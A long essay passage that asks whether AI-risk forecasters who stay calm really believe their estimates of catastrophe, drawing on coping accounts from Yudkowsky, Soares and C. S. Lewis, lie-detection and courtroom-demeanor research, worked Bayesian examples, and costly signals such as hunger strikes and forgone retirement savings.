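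Critics should also hesitate to treat strong feelings as a sign of good judgment. In response to the essay, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that strong emotions can bias beliefs. Avoiding emotion can also lead to mistakes. A commenter on *Feeling (instrumentally) Rational*, a later essay on the same subject, warns that someone who avoids sadness by not thinking about how high p(doom) is may end up working on things that don't reduce it. Her calm would then reflect a bad estimate, and questions about her predictions might well expose it.

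Kokotajlo's feelings have recently moved with his forecast. The day after he and his colleagues brought their dates forward in November 2026, he wrote online that he felt fear, sadness and anger, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). He had held a high p(doom) for years, but now he expected a crucial step towards catastrophe within about a year. Yudkowsky thinks emotions should work this way. But readers would have had nearly as much reason to think Kokotajlo meant the new forecast if he had posted it without mentioning his feelings, because he had already published his expectations, graded them and revised them.

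Judging belief by predictions therefore clears only those calm forecasters who say what they expect and revise their estimates when they are wrong. A critic can still deny that they *fully* believe, since full belief includes feelings. The test counts against anyone who gives an estimate but explains away every outcome, however upset they look. It is a better test than the one the man in the audience applied to Nora, and he could have used it by asking her what she expects, then asking in 2030 whether her estimate has changed.

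## The reply that calm can be chosen

Nora could also have told the man in the audience that she is calm on purpose. Suppose she decided years ago that distress would not lower the risk and would make her worse at her job, so she trained herself out of it. He could then infer that decision from her manner, but not her estimate. This reply matters most for Yudkowsky and Soares, because their estimates are so high that the psychology of fear doesn't fully explain their calm. Both say they choose how to respond to the danger and have described how they do it.

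### How Yudkowsky stays sane

When journalists ask Yudkowsky how he is coping with the end of the world, he usually says he has a great distaste for drama and remembers that "it's not about me". He gave a longer answer in *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (2025), though he doubted it would help anyone.

Yudkowsky's oldest method comes from fiction. He writes novels, and he refuses to be the character who goes mad as the world ends because that character is a cliché he wouldn't want to write. He began doing this at about nine, when he decided that being a clever child didn't mean he had to become Raistlin Majere, the bitter, sickly wizard of the *Dragonlance* novels. He thinks many journalists want to show their readers his "Tortured Soul", as parents take children to the zoo to stare at a strange animal. A breakdown would improve their story without helping him.

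Yudkowsky also refuses to treat the end of the world as a story about himself. Long before modern AI, he met someone who expected to build artificial general intelligence, a machine that could do any mental work a person can. After talking to him, this person began agonizing over having almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky rolled his eyes because they had found "a new way of being the story's subject", not because they had been nowhere near success. He applies the same rule to his own past. As a teenager he tried to speed up the development of self-improving AI, which he now considers a mistake. He says he worked out what he had done wrong, changed his policies and got on with the problem, without a great show of regret.

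Finally, he simply decides to stay sane. He thinks people often fall apart because they expect to. Someone who keeps telling herself that a breakdown would be only natural may later have one, so he avoids expecting one himself.

Yudkowsky distinguishes deciding to stay sane from believing something because it is useful, which he strongly opposes. He explains the difference with a trick for getting out of bed. He pictures himself getting up in a few moments, then lets the picture turn into movement. The picture feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan because its purpose is to move his body, not to describe the world. He doesn't have to think he is any more likely to get up than his record suggests. In the same way, he has decided to stay sane, but he says that deciding to *expect* to stay sane would itself be insane. He keeps a "firewall" between questions of fact and the consequences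 of believing one answer or another.

Yudkowsky's defense depends on his having changed how he will behave without changing his estimate. If he had calmed himself by concluding that humanity would probably survive, his calm would be a sign of disbelief, as his critics say. By his own account, he has changed only how he will behave as the danger gets closer.

He claims less control over his feelings than over his behavior. He allows that suffering may be like the pain of touching a hot stove, which a person can't prevent by deciding not to feel it. He knows of no way to switch it off and hasn't looked very hard for one, because he doesn't trust that to end well. On a podcast in 2023, he recalled his despair in 2015, when a conference on the dangers of AI led, in his view, to the founding of OpenAI. He said he did his "crying late at night" then, before picking himself up and carrying on. So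 at least one person who is almost certain of catastrophe has cried about it, though not in front of an audience.

The method has worked for at least one other person, Raymond Arnold, who asked Yudkowsky to write the essay. Arnold had noticed himself becoming melodramatic about extinction and found it helpful to hear that he could choose not to be.

### Picnics and darts

Soares, in *Replacing Guilt*, a series of essays on motivation from about 2015, gives a more general argument for separating one's mood from the state of the world. He says many people have an internal "grim-o-meter" that they try to keep accurate. After an earthquake in Nepal they become a little grimmer, and they may feel guilty if they can't stay grim for long enough. But he argues that a person's mood has only perhaps seven to twelve settings, so a gauge that registered the troubles of billions of people would be stuck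 at the maximum. If people rescaled it, it would swing widely in response to events that hardly affect them, such as an economic shock in China.

Soares thinks grimness exists to help people buckle down, so it should increase when their work gets harder and ease when they can rest. Someone can look at the worst things in the world, let "cold resolve" fill her, and then enjoy a picnic. He was partly correcting readers who had imagined that he was grim all day. He tells them to "adopt whatever demeanor you need to adopt to get the job done." He had followed this advice himself when the Spectator's writer found him "softly spoken" about ten years later.

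This advice is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's older instruction to fully feel whatever emotion fits the facts. One of his colleagues has suggested that each approach suits some people but is risky if taken too far.

Soares's argument is also a better defense of not grieving for billions of strangers than of not fearing for one's own family. He says the gauge is for local occasions, and a threat to Nora's daughter is very local. He could answer that grimness still needs a task, and that Nora has nothing to work on at ten at night, with her daughter asleep.

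C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, gave similar advice to people who feared nuclear war. In *On Living in an Atomic Age* (1948), he told them to live as they would have lived when the plague came to London almost every year. They and everyone they loved would have died someday even if no one had invented the bomb. If a bomb came, he wanted them to be "doing sensible and human things", such as working, bathing the children or playing darts. He wrote that bombs might break people's bodies but "need not dominate our minds."

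Lewis expected readers to object that the bomb might destroy civilization itself. He replied that the universe will run down in any case, and compared civilization to a ship certain to sink. He granted that the passengers would still care if the boiler might blow up now, but thought that those who knew the ship was sinking would be less desperate than those who vaguely imagined it would arrive somewhere. A commenter on a reposted copy of the essay objects that dying out thousands or millions of times sooner makes a considerable difference, and Scheffler would probably agree.

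Lewis also had religious reasons for calm. He believed that people are spirits from outside nature, so extinction on earth would not end everything that matters. Many AI forecasters don't share this belief. Some don't accept that they were going to die anyway, because they had hoped that technology would let them live for thousands of years. Lewis was calm partly because he thought less was at stake, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares say they can be calm without believing that.

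### Objections from Yudkowsky's readers

Kaj Sotala, who commented on Yudkowsky's essay, thinks people need more than a rule against behaving foolishly. Nothing has prepared them for the end of the world, so they may not know what a sane response would be. For example, someone whose life has meaning because she hopes to leave a mark on the world won't know what to do if the world is going to end. Someone replied to Sotala with a base plan, "Stay still, die quietly", saying that it is at least better than going crazy and that anyone who thinks of a better plan can switch to it. Another commenter thought this was far from enough. In his view, a sane person takes in the situation and keeps acting in ways that make sense given what she has learned. Some failures to do this are quiet and never appear in fiction, so a person could avoid every cliché and still not notice them.

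He suspected Yudkowsky of one such failure, protecting his composure with contempt. Yudkowsky writes that journalists have no hope of understanding his answer and that personality is the only thing real to them. David Gross, another commenter, suggested more kindly that a journalist who takes the danger seriously might ask how Yudkowsky copes because everyone else will soon have to cope too. Yudkowsky's critic argued that if he dismisses such people in advance, he also dismisses whatever they might have told him. Someone who stays calm this way may stop noticing evidence against his own views. Yudkowsky has written about the end of the world for two decades, so he can hardly be avoiding the subject, but he may not have faced how it has affected him.

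One reader doubted that anyone needs a method to stay calm. He argued that calm is the human default, and that Yudkowsky's explanation may be a half-conscious rationalization of it. He had heard ordinary people say that AI might kill everyone tomorrow, then go on with their usual lives. He also thought many people face their own imminent deaths rather calmly. When someone brought up the mass hysteria that supposedly followed a radio broadcast of *The War of the Worlds*, others replied that it was a myth.

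If this reader is right, the case against Nora loses its first premise. But Nora may be wrong about herself. She could sincerely say she chose to be calm when she would have been calm anyway.

### People who grieve, and one who looks away

Some people did break down. An organizer for PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, grew more and more anxious for about a year from March 2023. The organizer gave money and volunteered online but avoided anything more uncomfortable. Then one evening, sobbing in the shower, they finally felt that the world was going to end and that they weren't doing enough to stop it. They resolved to do whatever was most useful, even if they hated it, and started a local group in Phoenix. When they first handed out flyers, they expected mockery, but almost everyone was nice. The organizer still thinks everyone will probably die soon,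 but is now anxious only about things like talking to people and preparing presentations, so a stranger who met them before a talk would see stage fright but no fear of extinction.

Ruby (2025), a blogger, grieves openly in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*. He guesses that the chance of things going well may be 3 or 5 percent, and he compares the feeling to having a terminally ill loved one, except that everyone he has ever loved has the same illness. He had become a father the year before, and he doesn't know whether his daughter will reach adolescence. A speech at his wedding in 2015 imagined a time when "the lovers never need to die", and he cries because he no longer thinks that time will come.

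Ruby thinks people may ease a painful feeling by changing the world or making their beliefs truer, but not by adopting a comforting falsehood or distracting themselves so well that they neglect the problem. He asks whether someone who never thinks about doom is any better off than someone who doesn't believe in it. He has a tattoo to remind him to accept his feelings, and he finds that his grief often recedes when he stops fighting it. He calls this "the calm of not Struggling". He also enjoys good meals and exhilarating drives, and someone who saw him on one of those drives might not guess that he worries about AI.

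Sarah, who writes the blog *Longer Ramblings*, deliberately looks away from the risk. She divides her life between a Fast World, which AI will transform within a few years, and a Slow World, where there will always be a next year. She can bear the Fast World for minutes or hours at a time, and thinks people who are trying to reduce the risk should work in it but not live in it. When a friend gets engaged, she wants to look forward to decades of happiness with them, and to do so she is willing, in her words, to "delude myself as thoroughly as I can." She calls this a form of denial and defends it, quoting Lewis in support.

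Yudkowsky's firewall would not allow this, because Sarah tries to change what she expects, not only how she behaves. By her own account, she fits the critics' claim that calm people don't *fully* believe their estimates. But she isn't lying when she talks about AI, and she knows what she is setting aside and why, unlike the owner of the invisible dragon, who can't admit to himself what he expects.

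### An explanation that anyone could give

If Nora's calm is a policy, neither the man in the audience nor her friends can cite it as evidence of whether she believes her estimate. The policy would keep her just as composed if she thought the chance of catastrophe was 2 percent rather than 30 percent. Someone who privately considered the danger imaginary could also say that distress doesn't help and that she has decided to stay sane, and she might say it sincerely because she had mistaken her lack of fear for self-control.

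Visible distress would become weaker evidence too. One of Yudkowsky's readers said that "pathos works", and that looking insane may be compelling. If so, people who believe in the danger and want to alarm the public have a reason to show their fear or exaggerate it. They also have a reason to hide it, since listeners may find a weeping expert easier to dismiss.

People can also be wrong about what their coping methods do. Someone who had begun to have nightmares about dying within five years because of AI said they had earlier kept the fear away with half-conscious coping mechanisms. Most of these turned out to be reasons why language models would never become superintelligent, and the person stopped being calm when the reasons stopped being convincing. A critic would have been right to take the earlier calm as a sign of partial disbelief.

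How calm people react to troubles other than AI helps show whether they believe their estimates. Yudkowsky traces his policy back to childhood, and Soares's covers earthquakes and failed classes. Suppose Nora was just as calm when she knew her father was dying. Her calm about AI would then need no special explanation, though it still wouldn't prove that she believes her estimate. If she was distraught over her father's diagnosis and over a leaking roof, but never over human extinction, she could hardly explain her calm about AI by saying that she doesn't let things upset her.

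A policy of staying calm also fails sometimes. Another of Yudkowsky's readers, whom a commenter calls Cole, had no plans to go insane but was "pretty anxious about everyone dying". Cole used to read *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, before bed, and slept badly. Cole didn't connect the two until a girlfriend did, and slept fine after giving up the book. The people who live with Nora may have seen similar lapses that she never noticed and that a conference audience would never see. Someone who was calm because she didn't believe her own estimate would have no such lapses, although she could make some up.

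A better test is whether a person's expectations are as calm as their manner. If Nora has followed Yudkowsky's method, she has changed her behavior but not her forecast, so her description of 2045 should still include the chance of catastrophe, even if she sounds calm. Someone who doesn't believe their own estimate would probably leave it out. Sarah might too, but she could immediately explain that she was describing the Slow World.

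## What an observer can learn from a calm manner

The man in the audience saw Nora pour herself some water and decided she didn't believe her estimate. He was using her manner as evidence. Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is worthless, because it is equally common either way. The further the ratio is from 1, the more an observer should change his mind.

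### How much calm should count

Suppose the man starts out 80 percent sure that a speaker like Nora is sincere, meaning that she says what she thinks she believes. Suppose also that 70 percent of sincere speakers and 90 percent of insincere ones look calm. Out of 100 speakers, 80 are sincere, and 56 of them look calm. Of the 20 insincere speakers, 18 look calm. So 56 of the 74 calm speakers, or about 76 percent, are sincere. Nora's calm should therefore lower his confidence from 80 percent to about 76 percent.

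If she had been visibly distressed, she would have been one of 26 distressed speakers, 24 of whom were sincere, so his confidence should have risen to about 92 percent.

Likelihood ratios give the same answers faster. Confidence of 80 percent that she is sincere means odds of 4 to 1. The ratio for calm is 0.70 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.78, and multiplying 4 by 0.78 gives odds of about 3.1 to 1, or 76 percent. The ratio for distress is 0.30 ÷ 0.10, or 3, so the odds become 12 to 1, or 92 percent.

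The result is very different if only 20 percent of sincere people look calm. Then 16 sincere speakers and 18 insincere ones look calm, and Nora's calm should lower the man's confidence in her sincerity to about 47 percent.

| Sincere speakers who look calm | Confidence after seeing calm | Confidence after seeing distress |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 80% |
| 70% | 76% | 92% |
| 50% | 69% | 95% |
| 20% | 47% | 97% |

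The strongest case against Nora rests on the assumption that 81 percent of believers show distress, which puts it close to the bottom row. Her defenders think that fear depends on more than probability and that people can choose to be calm, which puts them nearer the top. Most of the dispute is about how often sincere people look calm.

The share of insincere speakers who look calm also matters, though critics seldom consider it. If half of the insincere speakers fake distress to make their warnings more persuasive, only the other half look calm, compared with 70 percent of the sincere ones. Nora's calm should then raise the man's confidence to about 85 percent.

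The critic's initial belief about the speaker's sincerity also matters. Suppose that 70 percent of sincere speakers and 90 percent of insincere ones appear calm. A critic who is only 30 percent sure that a speaker is sincere before she speaks should be 25 percent sure after seeing that she is calm. He may say that her manner revealed her insincerity, but he already had most of his doubt before he saw it.

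The right figures also depend on whether a critic accuses Nora of lying or of not fully believing her estimate. Full belief includes feelings, so full believers are less likely to look calm than people who are merely sincere. A critic could reasonably assume that 70 percent of sincere speakers would look calm, but only 20 percent of full believers. Nora's calm would then be poor evidence that she is lying and fairly good evidence that her belief is incomplete.

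Repeated displays of calm aren't always separate pieces of evidence, though critics often point out that forecasters have stayed calm for years. Suppose the man watched Nora give ten calm talks and multiplied the odds that she is sincere by 0.78 after each one. His confidence would fall from 80 percent to about 24, but he would be wrong to treat the talks as independent. If Nora is calm by temperament or by policy, anyone who has seen the first talk can predict the other nine, whether or not she is sincere. The same is true of talks by ten colleagues who learned public speaking at the same institute.

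### Judging honesty by watching

Nobody has measured how often sincere AI forecasters look calm, but psychologists have spent decades testing whether people can spot a liar. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 206 documents, in which 24,483 people judged whether others were telling the truth. In a typical study, each statement lasted a little under a minute, and half of the statements were lies. On average, the judges were right 54 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

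The judges rated 61 percent of the true statements and 52 percent of the lies as honest. The likelihood ratio for a verdict of "honest" is therefore 0.61 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.17. If an ordinary listener told the man that Nora seemed honest, his confidence should rise from 80 percent to 82. If the listener thought she was lying, it should fall to about 76, the same small drop that calm produced in the first example.

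Most of these judges could hear what the speakers said. Those who saw only a silent picture were right about 50.5 percent of the time, so they learned almost nothing from a speaker's face and gestures. Police officers, psychiatrists and other supposed experts did no better than other people who judged the same statements. Bond and DePaulo also reject the excuse that laboratory lies are too trivial to detect, since people who judged high-stakes lies did about as badly.

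They found that speakers who badly want to be believed look less honest, whether or not they are lying, which is a problem for anyone with an urgent warning. Judges who watched silent video believed 54 percent of statements from speakers with no special motive and 47 percent from motivated ones. Motive made no difference to how honest speakers sounded.

Observers might do badly because they look for the wrong signs, or because there are few good signs to find. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested both explanations by comparing the behavior that makes people suspect a lie with the behavior that goes with lying. The two matched rather well. For example, observers suspect people who give few details, and liars do tend to give fewer, but the correlation with lying is only about 0.2. Many signs of nervousness, such as fidgeting and blushing, have no consistent connection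 with lying. Hartwig and Bond conclude that teaching observers better signs would help less than finding ways to make liars and honest people behave more differently. The man could try this by asking Nora what would change her estimate, which would be harder for her to answer if she had made up the number than if she had worked it out.

People around the world expect liars to avoid eye contact and act nervous, according to Levine (2018). Critics of AI forecasters expect the reverse, so Nora's composure on a conference panel counts against her, though it would count in her favor in a police interview. The two expectations are compatible because the police look for fear of being caught, while Nora's critics look for fear of the catastrophe she describes. Most research on lying therefore tests a different idea from the critics'.

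Televised appeals for missing relatives are a closer comparison, because viewers expect grief and fear. *Cry Me a River* (ten Brinke and Porter, 2012) analysed, frame by frame, footage of 78 people who had pleaded in public for a relative's return. Courts later convicted about half of them of killing that relative. The killers often failed to imitate sadness convincingly and let traces of happiness show. In such appeals, honest relatives also say more about their pain and their hope of finding the person alive. So when a loss is recent and personal, the emotions people show are some evidence of whether they mean what they say.

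Ordinary viewers have trouble using it. In *Will Get Fooled Again*, Baker, ten Brinke and Porter (2013) showed 116 people twenty of these appeals, half of them made by people responsible for the disappearance. They concluded that even emotionally intelligent viewers are easy to fool. The man in the audience had no footage of Nora to replay, and she was not describing something that had happened to her family that week.

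All of this research is about lying. If Nora has only belief in belief, she thinks she is telling the truth, so she would pass even a perfect lie detector.

### Calm witnesses

Courts have long asked ordinary people to judge others by their manner, as the man did. Bond and DePaulo quote instructions telling American jurors to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand". The effect of a calm manner is best documented for women who report rape. *A meta-analysis of the emotional victim effect for female adult rape complainants* (Nitschke, McKimmie and Vanman, 2019) combined twenty experiments with 3,128 participants, including police officers, judges and mock jurors. People found a distressed complainant more credible than one who controlled her emotions. The effect was small to moderate. It was about as strong among professionals as among prospective jurors, and about the same whether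 people read her account or watched her give it.

These experiments show that people find a calm witness less credible, but not whether they should. The cases are simulated, so there is no fact about whether the calm complainant is lying. Nitschke and colleagues say that emotional demeanor is unrelated to honesty or accuracy, but they assume this and don't test it. Research on lie detection makes their claim plausible but does not prove it for rape cases in particular.

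A remark in the University of Queensland's announcement (2019) is more useful for Nora's case. It says that many complainants don't become distressed when they give evidence. They are describing something terrible that happened to them, and often a great deal depends on whether anyone believes them. If many of them stay composed, it would be surprising if only 20 percent of sincere forecasters did so while discussing something that may happen to everyone in twenty years. But "many" isn't a percentage, so the man can't tell from it whether to use 50 or 70 percent instead.

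Observers also need some idea of how much emotion to expect. *Incredibly emotional*, a study of Danish courtrooms, describes how lawyers and judges compare a victim's feelings with what seems appropriate to the crime. They expect a different reaction to violence than to a stolen bicycle, and they have seen many victims of both. Nobody has comparable experience to judge how a person should look when she mentions a 30 percent chance of human extinction at a conference.

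When people lack better evidence, they seem to rely more on manner. *Justice at Risk?* cites experiments in which unemotional defendants seemed less credible than emotional ones, but only when the other evidence was weak. An audience that knows only Nora's estimate and her tone of voice is in much the same position.

Strangers also misread the manner of some sincere people. *Autistic Adults May Be Erroneously Perceived as Deceptive and Lacking Credibility* gives one example. Knowing how a person usually behaves helps a little. In the experiments that Bond and DePaulo collected, judges who had already seen a speaker were right 56 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for judges who hadn't. Nora's sister, who knows what she is like when she is frightened, is probably a better judge than the man in the audience.

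### Who gets invited to speak

The argument that calm forecasters don't believe their own estimates relies on the claim that people with high estimates show little distress in public. But conference organizers and television producers decide who appears in public, and they have good reasons to prefer people who are composed enough to speak clearly.

Suppose 1,000 people in a field all sincerely expect a catastrophe, and 800 of them are visibly distressed, as the critics would predict, while 200 are calm. Organizers invite half of the calm people and one in forty of the distressed ones to speak, so audiences see 100 calm speakers and 20 distressed ones. The audiences may conclude that hardly anyone in the field is distressed, although four out of five are.

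Distressed people also stay out of public view. Someone as depressed as the student Nathan was is unlikely to accept an invitation to a panel. People also choose when to express their distress, as Yudkowsky did when he cried late at night.

*Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an essay on reasoning with probabilities, recommends that an observer ask what evidence he should expect to see, given how it reached him, and change his mind only to the extent that the actual evidence differs. If organizers invite only composed people to speak, he should expect a composed speaker and learns nothing new from her composure. He would learn more from seeing her on the evening after a frightening advance in AI, when nobody had selected her for the occasion.

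This doesn't make Nora any more likely to be sincere. If organizers select only for calm, they choose from the same 74 calm speakers as in the first example, of whom 56 are sincere. So the man could have lowered his confidence to 76 percent as soon as he saw her name on the program. This selection is a bigger problem for claims about the whole field, because observers don't see the people who would be counterexamples.

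Selection can also favor distress, since an editor who wants to show anguish may choose a visibly distressed forecaster over a calm one. We can only guess how strong either preference is.

### Hysterical or insincere

Critics can therefore dismiss people who warn about AI as hysterical if they seem frightened and as insincere if they seem calm.

This trap is old. In 1631 the German Jesuit Friedrich Spee, in *A Skeptic Looks at Witch Hunting*, described how judges treated a woman he called Gaia. If she showed fear in prison, they said her conscience was accusing her. If she showed none, they said witches typically hold their heads high and boast of their innocence. Spee pointed out that an innocent woman could naturally be afraid because she had heard about the torture, or unafraid because she knew she had done nothing. *The “Double Bind” of Gender‐Based Violence* describes a modern version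 in the cross-examination of women at a celebrity trial in California. The women faced such contradictory expectations that a lawyer could discredit them however they presented themselves.

Yudkowsky uses Spee's example in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* to argue that this reasoning is mathematically impossible as well as unfair. His rule is the one that consistent forecasters follow, that today's estimate must equal the weighted average of later ones, and it applies equally to the people who watch them. In the first example, the man has a 74 percent chance of seeing a calm speaker and a 26 percent chance of seeing a distressed one, so

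0.74 × 0.757 + 0.26 × 0.923 = 0.80.

If calm lowers his confidence, distress must raise it. If he expected to lower it whether Nora was calm or distressed, he should have done so before she came on stage, and then he would have learned nothing from her manner.

The two changes needn't be the same size. In this example calm is common and lowers the estimate of Nora's sincerity by four points, while distress is rare and would have raised it by twelve. A critic who thinks only 20 percent of sincere people look calm lowers his estimate by 33 points when someone is calm, and he must be 97 percent sure that anyone visibly distressed is sincere. He should therefore be almost certain about the blogger Ruby, who grieves openly. If he finds a reason to doubt her too, he isn't judging by manner.

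An observer can easily break this rule without noticing, because each speaker shows only one kind of behavior. Spee saw both halves of the trap because he heard the confessions of many condemned women. The trap can also exist when every critic is consistent. If one critic distrusts calm people and another distrusts frightened ones, a forecaster who reads both will feel that either manner counts against her.

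A single critic can consistently treat both calm and distress as signs of insincerity by specifying which kinds count. A commenter on *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the example of global warming, which should warm Europe unless it diverts the Gulf Stream, in which case it should cool Europe. Either result can support the theory if someone also checks the Gulf Stream. Similarly, a critic might say that flat calm and theatrical sobbing both suggest insincerity, while a catch in the voice suggests the opposite. Yudkowsky replied that such extra details are legitimate if people can observe them and specify them in advance. So the critic should write down what real distress looks like before the interview begins, whereas Gaia's judges decided which kind of fearlessness was suspicious after they had seen hers.

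A better answer for critics is that the two complaints are about different things. "Insincere" means that the speaker doesn't believe her estimate, and "hysterical" means that she believes it for bad reasons. Distress can be a sign of both sincerity and poor judgment.

*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 essay by someone who joined Yudkowsky's circle in 2011, makes the second complaint with some sympathy. The essayist thinks that AI is a real concern and that the warnings have sound logic behind them, but hears something besides logic in their "desperate tone". The essayist suggests that some people carry an old, buried pain and experience it as a fact about the world. They describe how doomed everyone is, and others agree. The agreement feels comforting but doesn't cure the pain, so they describe the doom again in stronger terms. The essayist is unsure whether this really happens and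 admits that it would be hard to disprove.

Even if the psychology is wrong, terror could distort an estimate in simpler ways, such as by making frightening arguments easier to remember than reassuring ones. The essayist also thinks fear suits some dangers better than others. People trapped in a burning house need to be alarmed, but alarm will only exhaust people whose house is sinking into quicksand over decades.

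None of this shows that the danger is small, since people can panic about real dangers. If terror has distorted a person's reasoning, listeners should give her estimate less weight and look for other evidence, which may be just as alarming. Researchers could test for this distortion by measuring people's moods before and after they become convinced of the danger, and by checking whether those who later become calmer for unrelated reasons also lower their estimates.

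A critic who accepts this argument can call frightened people unreliable and calm people insincere without contradicting himself. But he probably also wants to know whether to take a warning seriously, and for that the speaker must be both sincere and clear-headed. Whether she is both is a single question, so the rule applies to it, and calm and distress can't both count against her.

Suppose he thinks that half of the calm, sincere speakers have sound judgment on the subject, but only a fifth of the distressed, sincere ones do. In the first example, 28 of the 74 calm speakers are then both sincere and sound, or about 38 percent. About 5 of the 26 distressed speakers are both, or 18 percent. Before he knows a speaker's manner, the figure is 33 percent. Nora's calm makes him slightly less sure that she means what she says, but on his assumptions it should make him more inclined to listen to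 her.

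## Whether actions show belief better than manner does

The man in the audience could also ignore how Nora sounds and look at how she lives. She could easily state her estimate and stay calm whether or not she believed it. But some actions aren't worth taking unless a person holds the belief they profess, so people who don't hold it seldom take them.

### Acts that would be foolish without the belief

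When a villager who sells water from a well says that it is safe, his word is weak evidence that he believes it, but if he drinks the water every morning, his neighbors can reasonably conclude that he means it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2009 that people decide whom to believe partly by looking for such acts, which he called "credibility-enhancing displays", because language makes it easy to spread claims that the speaker doesn't accept. The Center for Mind and Culture's *The rise of religious ritual* explains how he applied the idea to religion, where demanding rituals help to convince onlookers that the participants are committed.

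A large personal sacrifice can be much stronger evidence of belief than a calm manner, but the absence of one is weak evidence of disbelief. Suppose that 20 percent of sincere forecasters would give up most of their savings because of the risk, and only 2 percent of insincere ones would. An observer who is 80 percent sure that a forecaster is sincere should become about 98 percent sure after learning that she has done this. If he learns that she hasn't, he should still be about 77 percent sure, because most sincere forecasters wouldn't do it either.

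Attari, Krantz and Weber (2016), in *Statements about climate researchers’ carbon footprints affect their credibility*, tested how much people care whether experts follow their own advice. In two large online surveys, Americans found climate researchers who used less energy much more credible than those who used more. They were also more willing to fly less, save energy at home and take public transportation on the low-energy users' advice. The same team later found that a researcher who had cut a large carbon footprint regained most of the lost credibility.

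These surveys show what persuades people, which isn't always good evidence. *No One's Perfect*, in Behavioral Scientist, reports the researchers' surprise that participants cared more about home energy use than about flying, although flying contributes far more to a researcher's footprint. Someone judging Nora could make the same mistake by focusing on her pension and overlooking her choice of career, which affects her life much more.

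### Giving up money, a job or food

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement that would have limited what he could say about the company. He expected to lose his shares as a result, which he thought made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' shares, but he couldn't have counted on that. Someone who privately put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent would have had little reason to take such a risk, though a person who hated being silenced might have taken it too.

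Coxon gave up a job when he resigned from Anthropic, but the resignation also made him famous, and a researcher who has worked at two leading laboratories can find other work. Even so, at least one hostile critic took the resignation as a sign of real belief. In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, Hamiel (2026) calls Coxon's prediction "absolutely preposterous" and suggests that he breathed in too many of his industry's fumes. Hamiel thinks Coxon is deluded, not lying. A sacrifice can show that a person believes something, but people have made great sacrifices for false beliefs.

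Staying in a job does not show disbelief either. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Coxon contacted Soares a day or two before resigning, and that Soares advised him to consider organizing his coworkers instead. Soares is now "super glad" that Coxon ignored him. But if someone nearly certain of catastrophe could recommend staying, a researcher who stays may have reasoned the same way.

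A hunger strike is harder to explain away. On September 1, 2025, the activist Guido Reichstadter began one outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, taking only electrolytes and vitamins. He wrote, "We are in an emergency. Let us act as if this emergency is real" (The SF Standard, 2025). A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, began a similar strike outside Google DeepMind in London. In November 2026 Elliot Callender, aged 22, began another outside Anthropic. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that he was on his tenth day on December 2.

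TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists eight conditions Callender published, any one of which would end his strike. They include a treaty to halt AI development, a label on Anthropic's products headed "AI might kill everyone", and a decline in his health past limits he had set. The last condition makes the strike less dangerous, but going without food for ten days still makes little sense for someone who thinks the danger is imaginary. He might want attention or the respect of other activists, but there are easier ways to get both.

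Other people have changed their private lives. Huxiu's *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (2026), a Chinese reprint of a Business Insider report by Rob Price, describes an AI researcher whom it calls Henry. He sees about a 50 percent chance that AI will become powerful enough within a few years to threaten everyone's survival. He has sworn off dating to concentrate on preventing this, and he gives a third of his income to AI safety groups. He also planned a shelter against engineered diseases, made from a pressurized tent, air filters and three years' food, for less than $10,000. The shelter is the most striking of these acts, but the donations and giving up dating are probably greater sacrifices.

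Few people go this far, and fewer tend to act as the action becomes more demanding. SmarterArticles reports that about 300 people joined a march through London's King's Cross in February 2026, which PauseAI called the largest protest ever held on AI safety. Yet in a survey the previous October, 53 percent of American adults said AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. People protest when they think it will help and when others they know are going, so a small crowd doesn't show that those who stay away are insincere. It does suggest that the belief has little influence on what most of them do.

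### What an estimate implies for a pension

Critics such as Ball ask why people who predict catastrophe live much as they did before. A simple economic model shows how much their habits ought to change. Suppose Nora has 100 units of wealth to divide between now and old age. Savings earn no interest, and *s* is the chance that she will survive to spend them. Her satisfaction rises with the logarithm of her spending, which means that each doubling adds the same amount, however rich she is. If she saves *x*, her expected satisfaction over both periods is

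ln(100 − *x*) + *s* × ln(*x*).

She should save until one more unit would do her as much good now as later, allowing for the chance that she won't be there. A unit spent now adds about 1/(100 − *x*), and a unit saved adds about *s*/*x*. These are equal when

*x* = 100*s* ÷ (1 + *s*).

| Chance of doom before old age | Savings out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50 |
| 10% | 47 |
| 30% | 41 |
| 50% | 33 |
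| 95% | 5 |
| 99.5% | 0.5 |

At 30 percent, Nora should save 41 units instead of 50. A friend looking at her bank statements would hardly notice the difference. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asks whether the risk is a reason not to invest in a pension. In this model, a 10 percent risk lowers savings by about a twentieth, so the article's readers should keep paying into their pensions.

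The same reasoning is a much stricter test for people who are almost certain of catastrophe. Someone who says 95 percent and still saves half of her wealth for old age either isn't using her estimate or has another reason to save. Soares passes this test. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), published in The Atlantic, reported that Soares had stopped saving for retirement. He still has a 401(k), an American retirement account, from his time at Google. He hasn't added to it for a decade, but that proves little, since people can't pay into a former employer's plan. However, he said again on a podcast in October 2026 that he doesn't save for retirement, and he also said that he sees a better than even chance that humanity has less than ten years left.

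Soares loses nothing by not saving if he is right about AI, but he could end up poor if he is wrong. Not saving would therefore be a bad risk for someone who only pretended to agree with him, though the risk would be smaller for someone with rich friends or a successful book.

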